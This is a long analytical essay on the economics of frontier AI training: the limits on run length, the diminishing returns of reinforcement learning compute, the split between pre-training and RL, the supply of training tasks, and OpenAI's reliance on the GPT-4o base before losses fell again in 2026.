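Some of the totals depend on which stages one includes. EngGPT2 trained for another week between pre-training and post-training, on 64 chips instead of 512. That made training almost a third longer but added only 2% to the compute. The table excludes such stages where the sources allow it, although Olmo 3's 47 days include short later stages.

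The upward trend in training length has not held among the runs that outsiders can check, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it has held among the leading models of 2026. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still lists longer training as one of three sources of compute growth, along with more chips and better chips. But its figure of fivefold growth per year is an average since 2020, so it would be about the same whether or not runs had stopped getting longer in 2023.

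### When runs would reach the limit

Epoch AI has published two forecasts of when training runs will stop getting longer. If developers stop at the optimum of 8.6 months, it expects runs to reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If the limit is one year, it expects runs to reach it in March 2029.

For the one-year limit, Epoch AI reports a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030 in its analysis, but 2026 to 2036 in the overview on the same page. The wider range looks more realistic for a trend based on 19 run lengths. Epoch AI also considers a three-year limit, which would move the date to 2031, with an 80% interval of 2028 to 2039.

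The different limits explain less than half of the 22 months between the two forecasts. The trend lines behind the March 2029 forecast imply that run length grows 1.5-fold a year, so runs would pass 8.6 months around May 2028, a year later than in the May 2027 forecast. That remaining year comes from different estimates of how long runs already are. The May 2027 forecast implies a run of about four months in February 2025, and the March 2029 forecast implies about 2.3 months, while Grok 3's run took three months.

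For December 2026, they imply about 7.5 and 4.8 months. Either would be longer than any language-model run since 2025 in the table above.

Both dates would be later if run length has been flat. If run length grew 1.4-fold a year from Grok 3's 90 days, it would reach 8.6 months in spring 2028. If leading runs still take 90 days at the end of 2026 and growth then resumes at the same rate, they would reach 8.6 months in early 2030.

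Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) makes a more cautious assumption. It starts from runs of 100 days, citing GPT-4 and Grok 3. In its low case, runs stay at that length because competition pushes developers to release better models often. In its high case, runs lengthen by 31% a year at first, then level off after 2030 at about nine months. In the median path between these cases, they lengthen by about 13% a year at first. If that rate held, runs would not reach 8.6 months until about 2033.

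The low case fits the largest runs of 2023 to 2025 best. If it continues to hold, runs may never hit the nine-month limit, and the slowdown that Epoch AI expected around 2027 would already have happened, hidden by a boom in chips.

### The 2023 test of the optimal-length model

A limit on run length is more credible if developers make the trade-off that produces it. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested whether they do in spring 2023. It combined several of Epoch AI's datasets into one covering 746 training runs. Most had no recorded length, and 95 remained after further filtering and correction.

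The longest of those runs lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That rules out the shortest upper limit predicted in the critique, 5.4 months, which takes into account better chips, better methods and growing budgets. It doesn't rule out the other limits of 9.1 months, 10.0 months and 3.5 years.

The six-month run was probably OpenAI Five. The critique doesn't name it but dates it to 2019, and 4,320 hours is exactly the 180 days of training that OpenAI counted towards the final system. Epoch AI now lists OpenAI Five at 296 days (9.7 months), counted from the first day of the run to the last. By that measure, it also exceeded the 9.1-month limit. But OpenAI kept changing its methods during training, so the run didn't meet the model's assumption that methods stay fixed.

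One other run in Epoch AI's list exceeds 8.6 months. DreamerV3, a 2023 system that learned to play games, trained for 272 days. Its average speed was about 9 trillion FLOP per second, a small fraction of what one H100 can do. Very long runs on so little hardware are not evidence of how long a leading developer would choose to train a model.

The author then looked for signs that researchers weigh training time against better chips. If they waited for better hardware, they would mostly train on recent chips. But the average run used a chip released 2.54 years earlier, which gave about half the computing speed per dollar of the best available chip. Larger runs did not use newer chips, and those above 10²⁰ FLOP used chips that were three years old on average.

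If the model were right, longer runs would also tend to use chips with less performance per dollar than shorter runs in the same year, because their developers had to start earlier. The author found no such relationship in the data as a whole, or in any single year except 2016, which had only four runs.

A further test found a strong correlation between run length and total computing per dollar, with an R² of about 0.85 among runs longer than 100 hours. The author took this to mean that researchers could have got more for their money by training longer. But a strong correlation was almost guaranteed, as the critique partly acknowledges. Total computing per dollar is the chip's speed per dollar multiplied by the run length, and run lengths in the data vary by several orders of magnitude.

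The author also emailed many AI researchers, but most did not reply or could not share details. The useful answers came from people in the online chat of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models. They said that researchers don't plan run lengths around future chips and methods because progress is too hard to predict. They also said that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through, and that switching to new training methods could lengthen a run. The GPT-4 claim is second-hand, but the general point fits OpenAI Five, whose run grew longer partly because the team kept improving it.

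On this evidence, the author was more than 95% confident that the model didn't describe how researchers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that this would stay true. The author still considered most of the model's upper limits plausible, because developers in a hurry would only choose shorter runs. The author's own rough estimate was a soft limit on run length of about six months before 2030, based on the longest run in the data. Extrapolating the longest run of each year gave 6.6 months for 2030.

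The data fit the model, but this is weak support for it, as the author says, because many other models would also predict that runs rarely last nine months. Even a developer that never thought about better chips would probably stop sooner, to release a product or free its cluster.

The rejection is well supported for ordinary research, but less so for the leading developers of 2026. The "large" group starts at 10²⁰ FLOP, and GPT-4's training run used about 200,000 times that much. The cost analysis also had to leave out Google's own chips, which the company does not sell, so it missed some of the largest runs.

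Most of the critique's tests also concern hardware, which accounts for only about a fifth of the reason to wait at Epoch AI's 2025 rates, and none of it for a team that already owns its chips. Better methods account for the rest, but the critique's only evidence about them is the comments from EleutherAI, so its case is weaker on the larger part of the argument.

The critique found no relationship between a run's length and its year, whereas Emberson found that run lengths among notable models grew by about 20% a year. In a later reply to the critique, a member of Epoch AI cited growth of around 30% a year over the previous decade and projected nine-month runs by the end of the 2020s. Run lengths were flat from 2023 to 2025, which fits that projection better than the May 2027 date Epoch AI published later.

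### Whether competition enforces the optimum

Sevilla and colleagues argue that developers far from the optimal length "will be outclassed", which is also a reply to this kind of evidence. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether anyone plans around the optimal length.

Epoch AI's list offers some support. Of the language models listed, Gemini 1.0 Ultra had both the most compute and the longest run in the last quarter of 2023, and Mistral Large had both in the first quarter of 2024. But compute depends partly on run length, so longer runs will tend to use more of it even if no developer is near the optimum.

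In other quarters, the developer with more computing power used more training compute despite a much shorter run. GPT-3 trained for 15 days and used six times the compute of Google's GShard, which trained for 42. At the end of 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG used more than twice the compute of GLaM in 32 days, compared with GLaM's 57. Falcon-180B had the longest language-model run in the list, at 180 days, but used less compute than Amazon Titan, which came out in the same month after a 48-day run. It also used less than a fifth of the compute of GPT-4, which came out six months earlier, because OpenAI's cluster worked about ten times as fast as Falcon's.

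Developers differ in computing power by much more than any of them could gain from a better run length. Long runs often come from developers with relatively few chips, who train for more months to make up part of the difference.

The reply also doesn't explain why the largest runs stayed near three months. If the optimum is 8.6 months, a three-month run gives up about a third of the effective compute available by a fixed deadline. That would be a serious handicap against an equally funded rival, so competition should have made runs longer after 2023. Perhaps developers gain more from releasing early than from the extra training, as the low case in Epoch AI's 2025 projection assumes.

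The optimum may also be shorter than 8.6 months. If methods improve tenfold a year and new chips can join a run, the optimum is about four months, and a three-month run loses only a few percent. Both explanations predict runs of roughly the length that developers chose, so the observed lengths can't distinguish between them.

The competitive argument has held up better as an upper limit, though it has had few real tests. No language model in the list trained for longer than six months, so the list has no example of a leading model falling behind because its run was too long. The closest case is OpenAI Five, which lost to the freshly trained Rerun.

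## How much extra reinforcement learning improves a model

If pre-training runs stay near three months, reinforcement learning (RL) is the main way left to train one model for longer. Whether that makes up for slower growth elsewhere depends on how much a model improves with each added month. The best public evidence comes from small models and from charts with missing axis labels. It suggests that a long RL run improves a model quickly at first and then more and more slowly, unless the developer also adds new tasks or switches to a better base model.

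### An S-shaped curve

Developers have long been able to predict the result of a large pre-training run from smaller ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make RL equally predictable, and spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate *R*, the share of attempts that were correct, followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of RL compute *C*:

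*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. The curve holds for one model and one set of training problems.

The S-curve predicted the longest run well. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours, then continued training to 100,000. The fit put the ceiling on the pass rate at 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual shape for pre-training, would have put the ceiling at 1.0 from the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, an S-curve fitted to 16,000 chip-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

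The experiments also separated choices that raise the ceiling from choices that mostly change how fast a model approaches it.

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling; Scout beat the 8-billion model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of attempts | Slower start, higher ceiling |
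| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling up from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer learning rule | Higher ceiling |
| Updating the model while it is still writing other attempts | Speed |
| How to average and rescale the scores | Mostly speed |

Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of the altered versions, even the one with the old learning rule, reached nearly the same maximum performance and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. So the gains from different improvements in method overlap a good deal. Once the recipe is sound, a bigger model, longer answers and larger batches seem to be more dependable ways to raise the maximum.

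For ScaleRL, *B* was about 2. Putting that into the formula shows how quickly the returns fall.

| RL compute relative to *C*_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

Suppose a developer extends an RL run from three months to nine on the same chips. If the first three months of compute reached *C*_mid, the extension takes the model from 50% of the possible gain to 90%. If they reached four times *C*_mid, it takes the model from 94% to 99%, so the extra six months add little. A long run stays worthwhile only if the developer keeps raising the maximum possible gain, as NVIDIA did when it added tasks and lengthened answers during its run on a small model.

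Even the curve may slightly overstate the improvement. In runs with small batches, the model kept improving on the held-back problems, which resembled its training problems, after it had stopped improving on outside tests.

### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in October 2025 from charts OpenAI had published about its own models. He compared RL with inference, the computing a model does to answer a question. A reasoning model can use more inference by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers.

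OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, plot scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against compute. The score rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning (RL) compute. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes and nearly straight lines, and the RL line is about half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times more compute, the square of the increase needed with inference.

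OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord worked from the spacing on the axes. He found some support in a chart from the launch of o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1. It shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. o1 also needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, as the rule predicts for a tenfold difference in RL. On tests of software engineering and graduate-level science, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord inferred from the rule itself.

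To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL compute has to grow by the square of the inference factor to give the same improvement, matching 100 times more pre-training would take a million times more RL. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before.

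At Ord's slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points on AIME. Tripling the length of an RL run on the same chips would add about seven points. Letting the finished model write 1.7 times as many tokens would add about the same, but the developer would pay for the extra tokens every time someone used the model.

While RL was a small part of training, developers could improve models by scaling it up without adding much to total training compute. If a developer starts with RL at 1% of pre-training compute, multiplying RL by ten raises total training compute by only 9%.

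| RL compute relative to pre-training | Increase in total compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning (RL), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, suggested that the model used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point by October 2025 but were probably close, and that one more tenfold increase in RL would be the last cheap one.

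Earlier the same month, Ord had also argued that much of the gain from RL comes from enabling models to use more inference. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed it was built on. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 points higher. The gap was only six points when both models used the same number of tokens, and the other 28 came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Longer chains accounted for 63% of the gain on graduate-level science questions and 92% on a mock version of AIME. If this holds generally, a developer that adds months of RL can get most of the benefit only if it also spends more on every answer.

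These estimates rest on little data. The RL slopes come from one company and mainly one competition, and the comparison of Claude models depends on a guess about which base model Anthropic used. The conversion to pre-training multiplies two rough ratios and extrapolates the result across six orders of magnitude. The 10,000-fold figure is a fair reading of OpenAI's charts, but the million-fold figure is much less certain.

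### How large the penalty is

Some replies disputed Ord's explanation. Ord had pointed out that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training does, because a long attempt may produce only one bit of feedback (right or wrong). One commenter answered that a constant disadvantage of this kind would move the whole line to the right without making it flatter. The line would get flatter only if RL became less informative as training went on.

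That can happen when attempts get longer. In DeepSeek's training of R1, answers grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Ord agreed that the constant handicap had the wrong mathematical form to be the explanation, and calculated that growing answers would halve the slope. The commenter noted that a developer could limit this effect by controlling the length of answers.

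Another possible cause is overfitting, where the model gets better at its training tasks but the gains carry over less and less to other tasks. The commenter was more optimistic about this problem. While RL was cheap, developers could increase its compute much faster than its supply of tasks. As compute becomes the larger expense, they have more reason to spend on tasks too, which should improve the slope. The commenter guessed that RL would be worse than pre-training by a power of 1.5 to 2, compared with Ord's power of 3.

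If training runs stop getting longer, the growth of pre-training compute loses a factor of 1.4 each year. To replace it, RL compute would have to grow each year by an extra factor of 1.4 raised to one of these powers. The last column shows how long RL runs would become if they started at one month and the extra compute came entirely from making them longer.

| RL worse than pre-training by a power of | Extra RL growth needed per year | Length of the RL run after three years |
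|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7-fold | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 2.0-fold | 7.5 months |
| 3 | 2.7-fold | 21 months |

This is a rough calculation that nobody in the discussion made, and it assumes that a power fitted to one range of compute holds everywhere. But it shows how much the result depends on whose estimates are right. With the commenter's estimates, longer RL runs could cover the shortfall for about three years before they reached nine months, while with Ord's they would pass nine months during the third year.

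One commenter asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if it ran for 100 times longer. If it couldn't, RL raises the level of performance at which extra inference stops helping, and a fixed exchange rate between RL and inference leaves out much of RL's benefit. Ord accepted that RL makes longer reasoning possible, but replied that the developer still has to pay for that reasoning afterwards. Another reply to Ord was that inference costs need not be permanent, because a developer can collect a model's long, correct solutions and train the next model on them so that it needs fewer tokens to do the same work.

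Vladimir Nesov, who made the hardware projection described earlier, also expects the easy gains to end, but for a different reason than Ord. He thought in 2025 that recent progress had sped up because RL was rapidly catching up with pre-training in scale. Once it has caught up, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. If the acceleration stopped soon, he wrote, its lasting effect would be to put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. On this view, RL can be very useful without providing continuing growth. Lengthening RL runs would provide another one-time gain, since run length is also limited.

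### Dividing compute between pre-training and RL

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it among the stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

Shen and colleagues pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human chess games, written as sequences of moves. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, as a language model writes out its reasoning. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles, and an attempt scored 1 only if every move was correct. To study the division of compute, they started RL from models with 36 combinations of size and amount of pre-training, at four sizes between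 20 million and 680 million parameters.

One formula fitted the results:

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g* × (log₁₀ *C*_RL − 20)

*R* is the share of puzzles solved on a single try, *L* is the pre-training loss, and *C*_RL is RL compute in FLOP. A lower pre-training loss raises *f*, so the model scores higher after the same amount of RL. More pre-training text raises *g*, so the model gains more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same months of RL therefore improve a well-trained base model more than a weak one.

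Shen and colleagues then used the formula to find the best split at many budgets. The best share for RL rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. In the actual runs with the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, extra pre-training improves the model so much that it is better to delay RL. As the budget grows, the loss falls more slowly while *g* keeps rising, so the best RL share increases.

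Extending this trend to a leading language model would be unwise. The largest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of Grok 4's training compute. The formula is also a straight line fitted to the early part of an S-curve, because most of the runs were too short to show a ceiling. It therefore cannot predict where more RL stops helping, which matters most at large budgets. Chess is also easier to score than most useful work because each puzzle has one right answer, and the models needed a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Shen and colleagues say their numbers are not predictions for language models.

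One study provides a little more evidence that longer pre-training improves the results of RL. It pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pre-training scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. But the study used only one model size and did not look for the best split between pre-training and RL.

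RL's share of compute also understates its share of training time, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. In the LessWrong example, RL runs at 12% of the chips' peak speed and pre-training at 40%. At those speeds, RL would take 45% of the chip time if it used 20% of the FLOP, and 56% if it used 28%. On a fixed cluster, RL could therefore take about half of a model's training time while using less than a quarter of the compute.

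The best split of compute between pre-training and RL for a real product may depend less on such curves than on what each stage can teach. In the discussion of Ord's essay, one commenter imagined a developer whose ideal RL share would be 5% for skills that either stage can teach, but who might still give RL 70% because some skills, such as working with particular software over many steps, hardly appear in ordinary text. The same commenter expected natural text to run out at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pre-training. After that, even inefficient RL could improve a model more than repeating old text would.

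### How many steps fit into a run

RL also takes time that more compute can't fully eliminate, because its steps run one after another and each step has to wait for the model's attempts to finish.

Nesov's LessWrong example of 6,400 steps in three months has the model writing 40 tokens a second in each attempt. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2 terabytes and fits on four servers of eight H200 chips, with room left to work on about 200 attempts at once. To add one token to each attempt, the chips in each server have to read through their memory, which takes about 25 milliseconds. The four servers do this in turn, so each token takes a tenth of a second, which gives 10 tokens a second. A common technique, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, raises this to 40.

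Extra servers don't speed up an attempt, but leaving much of the memory empty can speed it up somewhat, because the chips then have less to read. Nesov thought this could roughly double the pace, though each chip would handle fewer attempts. The speedup can't be much larger, because the chips still have to read the parameters.

How many steps a model needs is an open question, but the longest ScaleRL run took 7,400. If Khatri and colleagues used the 80 chips they describe for a single run, that run probably lasted about 52 days, with steps of about ten minutes and attempts of at most 14,000 tokens. The table applies Nesov's speed to a run with the same number of steps but longer attempts.

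| Tokens per attempt | Time per step | Time for 7,400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 200,000 | 83 minutes | 14 months |
| 1 million | 7 hours | 5.9 years |

The run with million-token attempts could be shortened by overlapping the steps, so that the model begins new attempts before the old ones are finished. Khatri and colleagues let the training chips get up to eight steps ahead of the chips writing the attempts, and found that eight worked best among the values they tried. In OpenAI's Dota training, however, a lag of about eight versions slowed learning considerably. With eight steps in progress, the run would shrink from 5.9 years to about nine months, given enough chips to work on eight times as many attempts at once. It would then just about fit within Epoch AI's limit. It is unknown whether a lag of eight remains harmless when each attempt takes seven hours,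 since the ScaleRL attempts were far shorter.

### The supply of tasks

A long training run uses up its supply of useful problems. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, or on none, all the attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. As the model improves, more of a fixed set of problems reaches that threshold, and those that remain may be too hard for the model to solve on any attempt.

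Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks at the right difficulty, each with a reliable way to score it. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practice skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. According to one account that cites SemiAnalysis, the leading developers spend several billion dollars a year on human-created training data. That is small next to OpenAI's $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, so developers could afford to buy many more tasks if compute were giving poor returns without them.

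Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, doubts that adding training tasks is a lasting way to improve models. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them Excel in advance. This objection is stronger for the distant future than for the next few years, because a developer that can't yet build such a model still has to choose between adding tasks and training on the current ones until they stop helping.

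Some long tasks can be built from short ones. Researchers have chained school-level mathematics problems together, so that each answer feeds into the next problem, and lengthened the chains as the model improved. The model learned for longer before its progress levelled off, and its scores also rose on competition problems that were not built this way. This method is useful for arithmetic and logic, but it is less clear how to assemble a month of engineering work from short exercises.

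### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

More months of RL would be worth less if RL only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, because the gains would end once all of the base model's hidden abilities were in use. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov sees signs that current methods might mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. If so, and if pre-training growth also slows, he thinks important capabilities could take decades longer to arrive.

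The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), whose result Shen and colleagues summarise. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with RL did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them with a large number of attempts. The chess experiments partly support this. RL clearly raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one try, but for the larger models it barely changed the share solved within 16 tries, and sometimes slightly lowered it. Extra pre-training often improved the 16-try share more than RL did.

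However, a test that allows many attempts at each problem shows a new ability only if the base model almost never succeeds. A base model that succeeds on 5% of its tries will succeed at least once in 16 tries 56% of the time, and almost always in 128. If RL raises its success rate from 5% to 90%, the 128-attempt test will show almost no improvement, but a user who gets one answer and can't check it will get a correct one far more often.

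Shen and colleagues found direct evidence that RL does more than sharpen a model's existing preferences. They compared the model's probability for each legal chess move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the model, one mathematical transformation should turn the old probabilities into the new ones in every position. It fitted only moderately well, and the amount of sharpening varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why success within 16 tries barely rose.

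The model could already produce the move with a probability of 4%, so a sceptic can say that RL only drew out an existing ability here too. The case for new abilities is stronger where RL combines simple skills. According to Shen and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models learned to combine skills from pre-training into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw models fail at some problems for a long time before suddenly learning to solve them, while other problems stayed out of reach. Khatri and colleagues cite evidence from a longer run, ProRL, in which about 2,000 steps of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model led to solution strategies that its base model had not shown.

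These results make it unlikely that RL is limited to what the base model does readily. They fit the idea that RL needs a base model that either succeeds at a task occasionally or has the separate skills the task requires. The chess models, for example, learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. A better base model meets this requirement on more tasks, which is another reason to doubt that endless RL on an old model can replace pre-training a new one. But all of these experiments are small, and a leading developer's RL covers far more kinds of task.

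### Why longer tasks have not visibly slowed progress

Patel's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026) offered money for an explanation of why AI progress seemed as fast as ever, or faster, when there were two reasons to expect it to have slowed by now. Models now train on tasks that take much longer, so they get less feedback per FLOP, and developers can't repeat the huge early increases in RL compute.

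The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that developers may be using their compute far more efficiently, often by fixing plain mistakes. He mentions a story that OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a number format that was too imprecise. ScaleRL reports that a similar fix, more precise arithmetic in one layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Such fixes can hide a falling return on compute for a while, but not indefinitely, because each can be made only once.

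Goedecke also thinks that some of the recent jump in models' abilities came from traits such as persistence. A model that stops giving up on long tasks can suddenly finish many more of them without getting better at the individual steps. He also doubts that people can judge the pace of progress at all, now that models are often as capable as the people judging them. This doubt applies more to general impressions than to tests of which tasks a model completes.

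Such tests may be part of the answer, because errors add up over many steps. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of the tasks. At 99.9%, it finishes 90%, and the longest task it completes half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues more generally that small gains in accuracy on single steps can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. RL could therefore have sharply diminishing returns on short problems, as Ord and Khatri et al. found, while the length of task that models can handle keeps growing quickly. This arithmetic is only a guide, because real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

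METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete half the time. An analysis of METR's data from early 2026 found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of compute spending. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. But this doesn't show that the returns to RL have held up, because OpenAI's pre-training losses also began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the progress since then came from RL and how much from pre-training.

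## Whether developers extend old base models or train new ones

Small experiments suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) can't substitute for better base models indefinitely, but they don't show how long a leading developer can put off training a new one. OpenAI's record from 2024 to 2026 is the best evidence on that. The company stayed competitive for about 18 months with models built on one base model, then started producing better ones every few months.

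### Eighteen months on GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis write that it was the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, the company's flagship models until about the end of 2025. They credit the gains of those 18 months entirely to post-training and more RL compute.

The loss data fit this account. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale. Epoch AI gives o3 147.1, so the gap is 20 to 22 points. Models without reasoning gained about six points a year on this index. At that pace, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI made it in 11 months.

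| Model | Release | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first seven months, which added about 16 points. The next four months added 4.4 points, and the four after that added 2.9. Each score is uncertain by a point or two, so we can't tell whether the last two gains differ, but the first was clearly the largest. We would expect this pattern if RL improves a model quickly at first and then more slowly.

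Google took nearly the opposite route with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, applying light RL to a stronger base model. Kourabi and Patel believe that Google spent less than 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and that it gained a lot from scaling up pre-training. The model still scored within three points of o3, which used heavy RL on an old base and came out about two weeks later. The 90% intervals of the two scores overlap.

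The GPT-4o record supports Lambert's forecast of fewer pre-training runs better than his forecast of longer RL runs, because OpenAI hasn't published how long any of its RL runs lasted. OpenAI probably also kept training the base model. Kourabi and Patel say it uses data from its various projects in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL in which a model learns from carefully chosen material. So some of the gain may have come from further training similar to pre-training.

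### Why OpenAI kept its old base

In February 2025, nine months after GPT-4o, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model with a new base, but it went on building its flagship models on GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems", which implies that the company would have replaced GPT-4o sooner if it could.

Whatever those problems were, GPT-4.5 still reached a low loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that GPT-4.5 scores about as well on OpenAI's measure as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. By that measure, OpenAI already had a base in early 2025 that its regular models took another year to match. Weights & Biases reports that the GPT-4.5 team judged its work by loss and believed that small improvements in loss could bring disproportionately large changes in behaviour. GPT-4.5 fits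 that belief poorly, since OpenAI did not base its next flagship on it despite its better loss.

The most likely obstacle is model size. On the eight-chip servers of early 2025, a very large model was slow and expensive to run, and even more so to train with RL. A developer may reasonably keep training a smaller, weaker base model until better servers arrive, as the 72-chip systems did over the following year. On this reading, OpenAI partly chose the delay, but had little alternative given the hardware of the time.

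So the 18 months show that a developer can keep up with its rivals on an old base for that long, but not that it would choose to. Anthropic, xAI and Google were all improving their bases during that time, and OpenAI did the same as soon as it could.

### The loss data of November 2026

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use pre-training loss to agree on shared safety limits. He sees a language model as a compressor of text and thinks better compression explains much of the progress in AI.

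The chart gives the loss as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). A loss of 0.91 therefore means that the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%. The values below are OpenAI's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the probabilities added.

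| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found at METR begins in February 2026. Before then, their fitted line falls by 0.022 a year. But the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, equal to more than three and a half years of decline at that rate. Nearly all of the early progress therefore came in the first few months. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for GPT-4.5. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

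The slow period in this comparison thus includes a long stall. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 by November 2026, loss falls by an average of about 0.04 a year. The recent pace of 0.156 a year is about four times that average, which is still very fast but less startling than a sevenfold increase.

### A breakthrough or a backlog

Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws predict slower falls in loss, because each further reduction needs a larger multiple of compute. Something else must have changed in 2026. One possible explanation is that two years of delayed work came out together, and gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered this.

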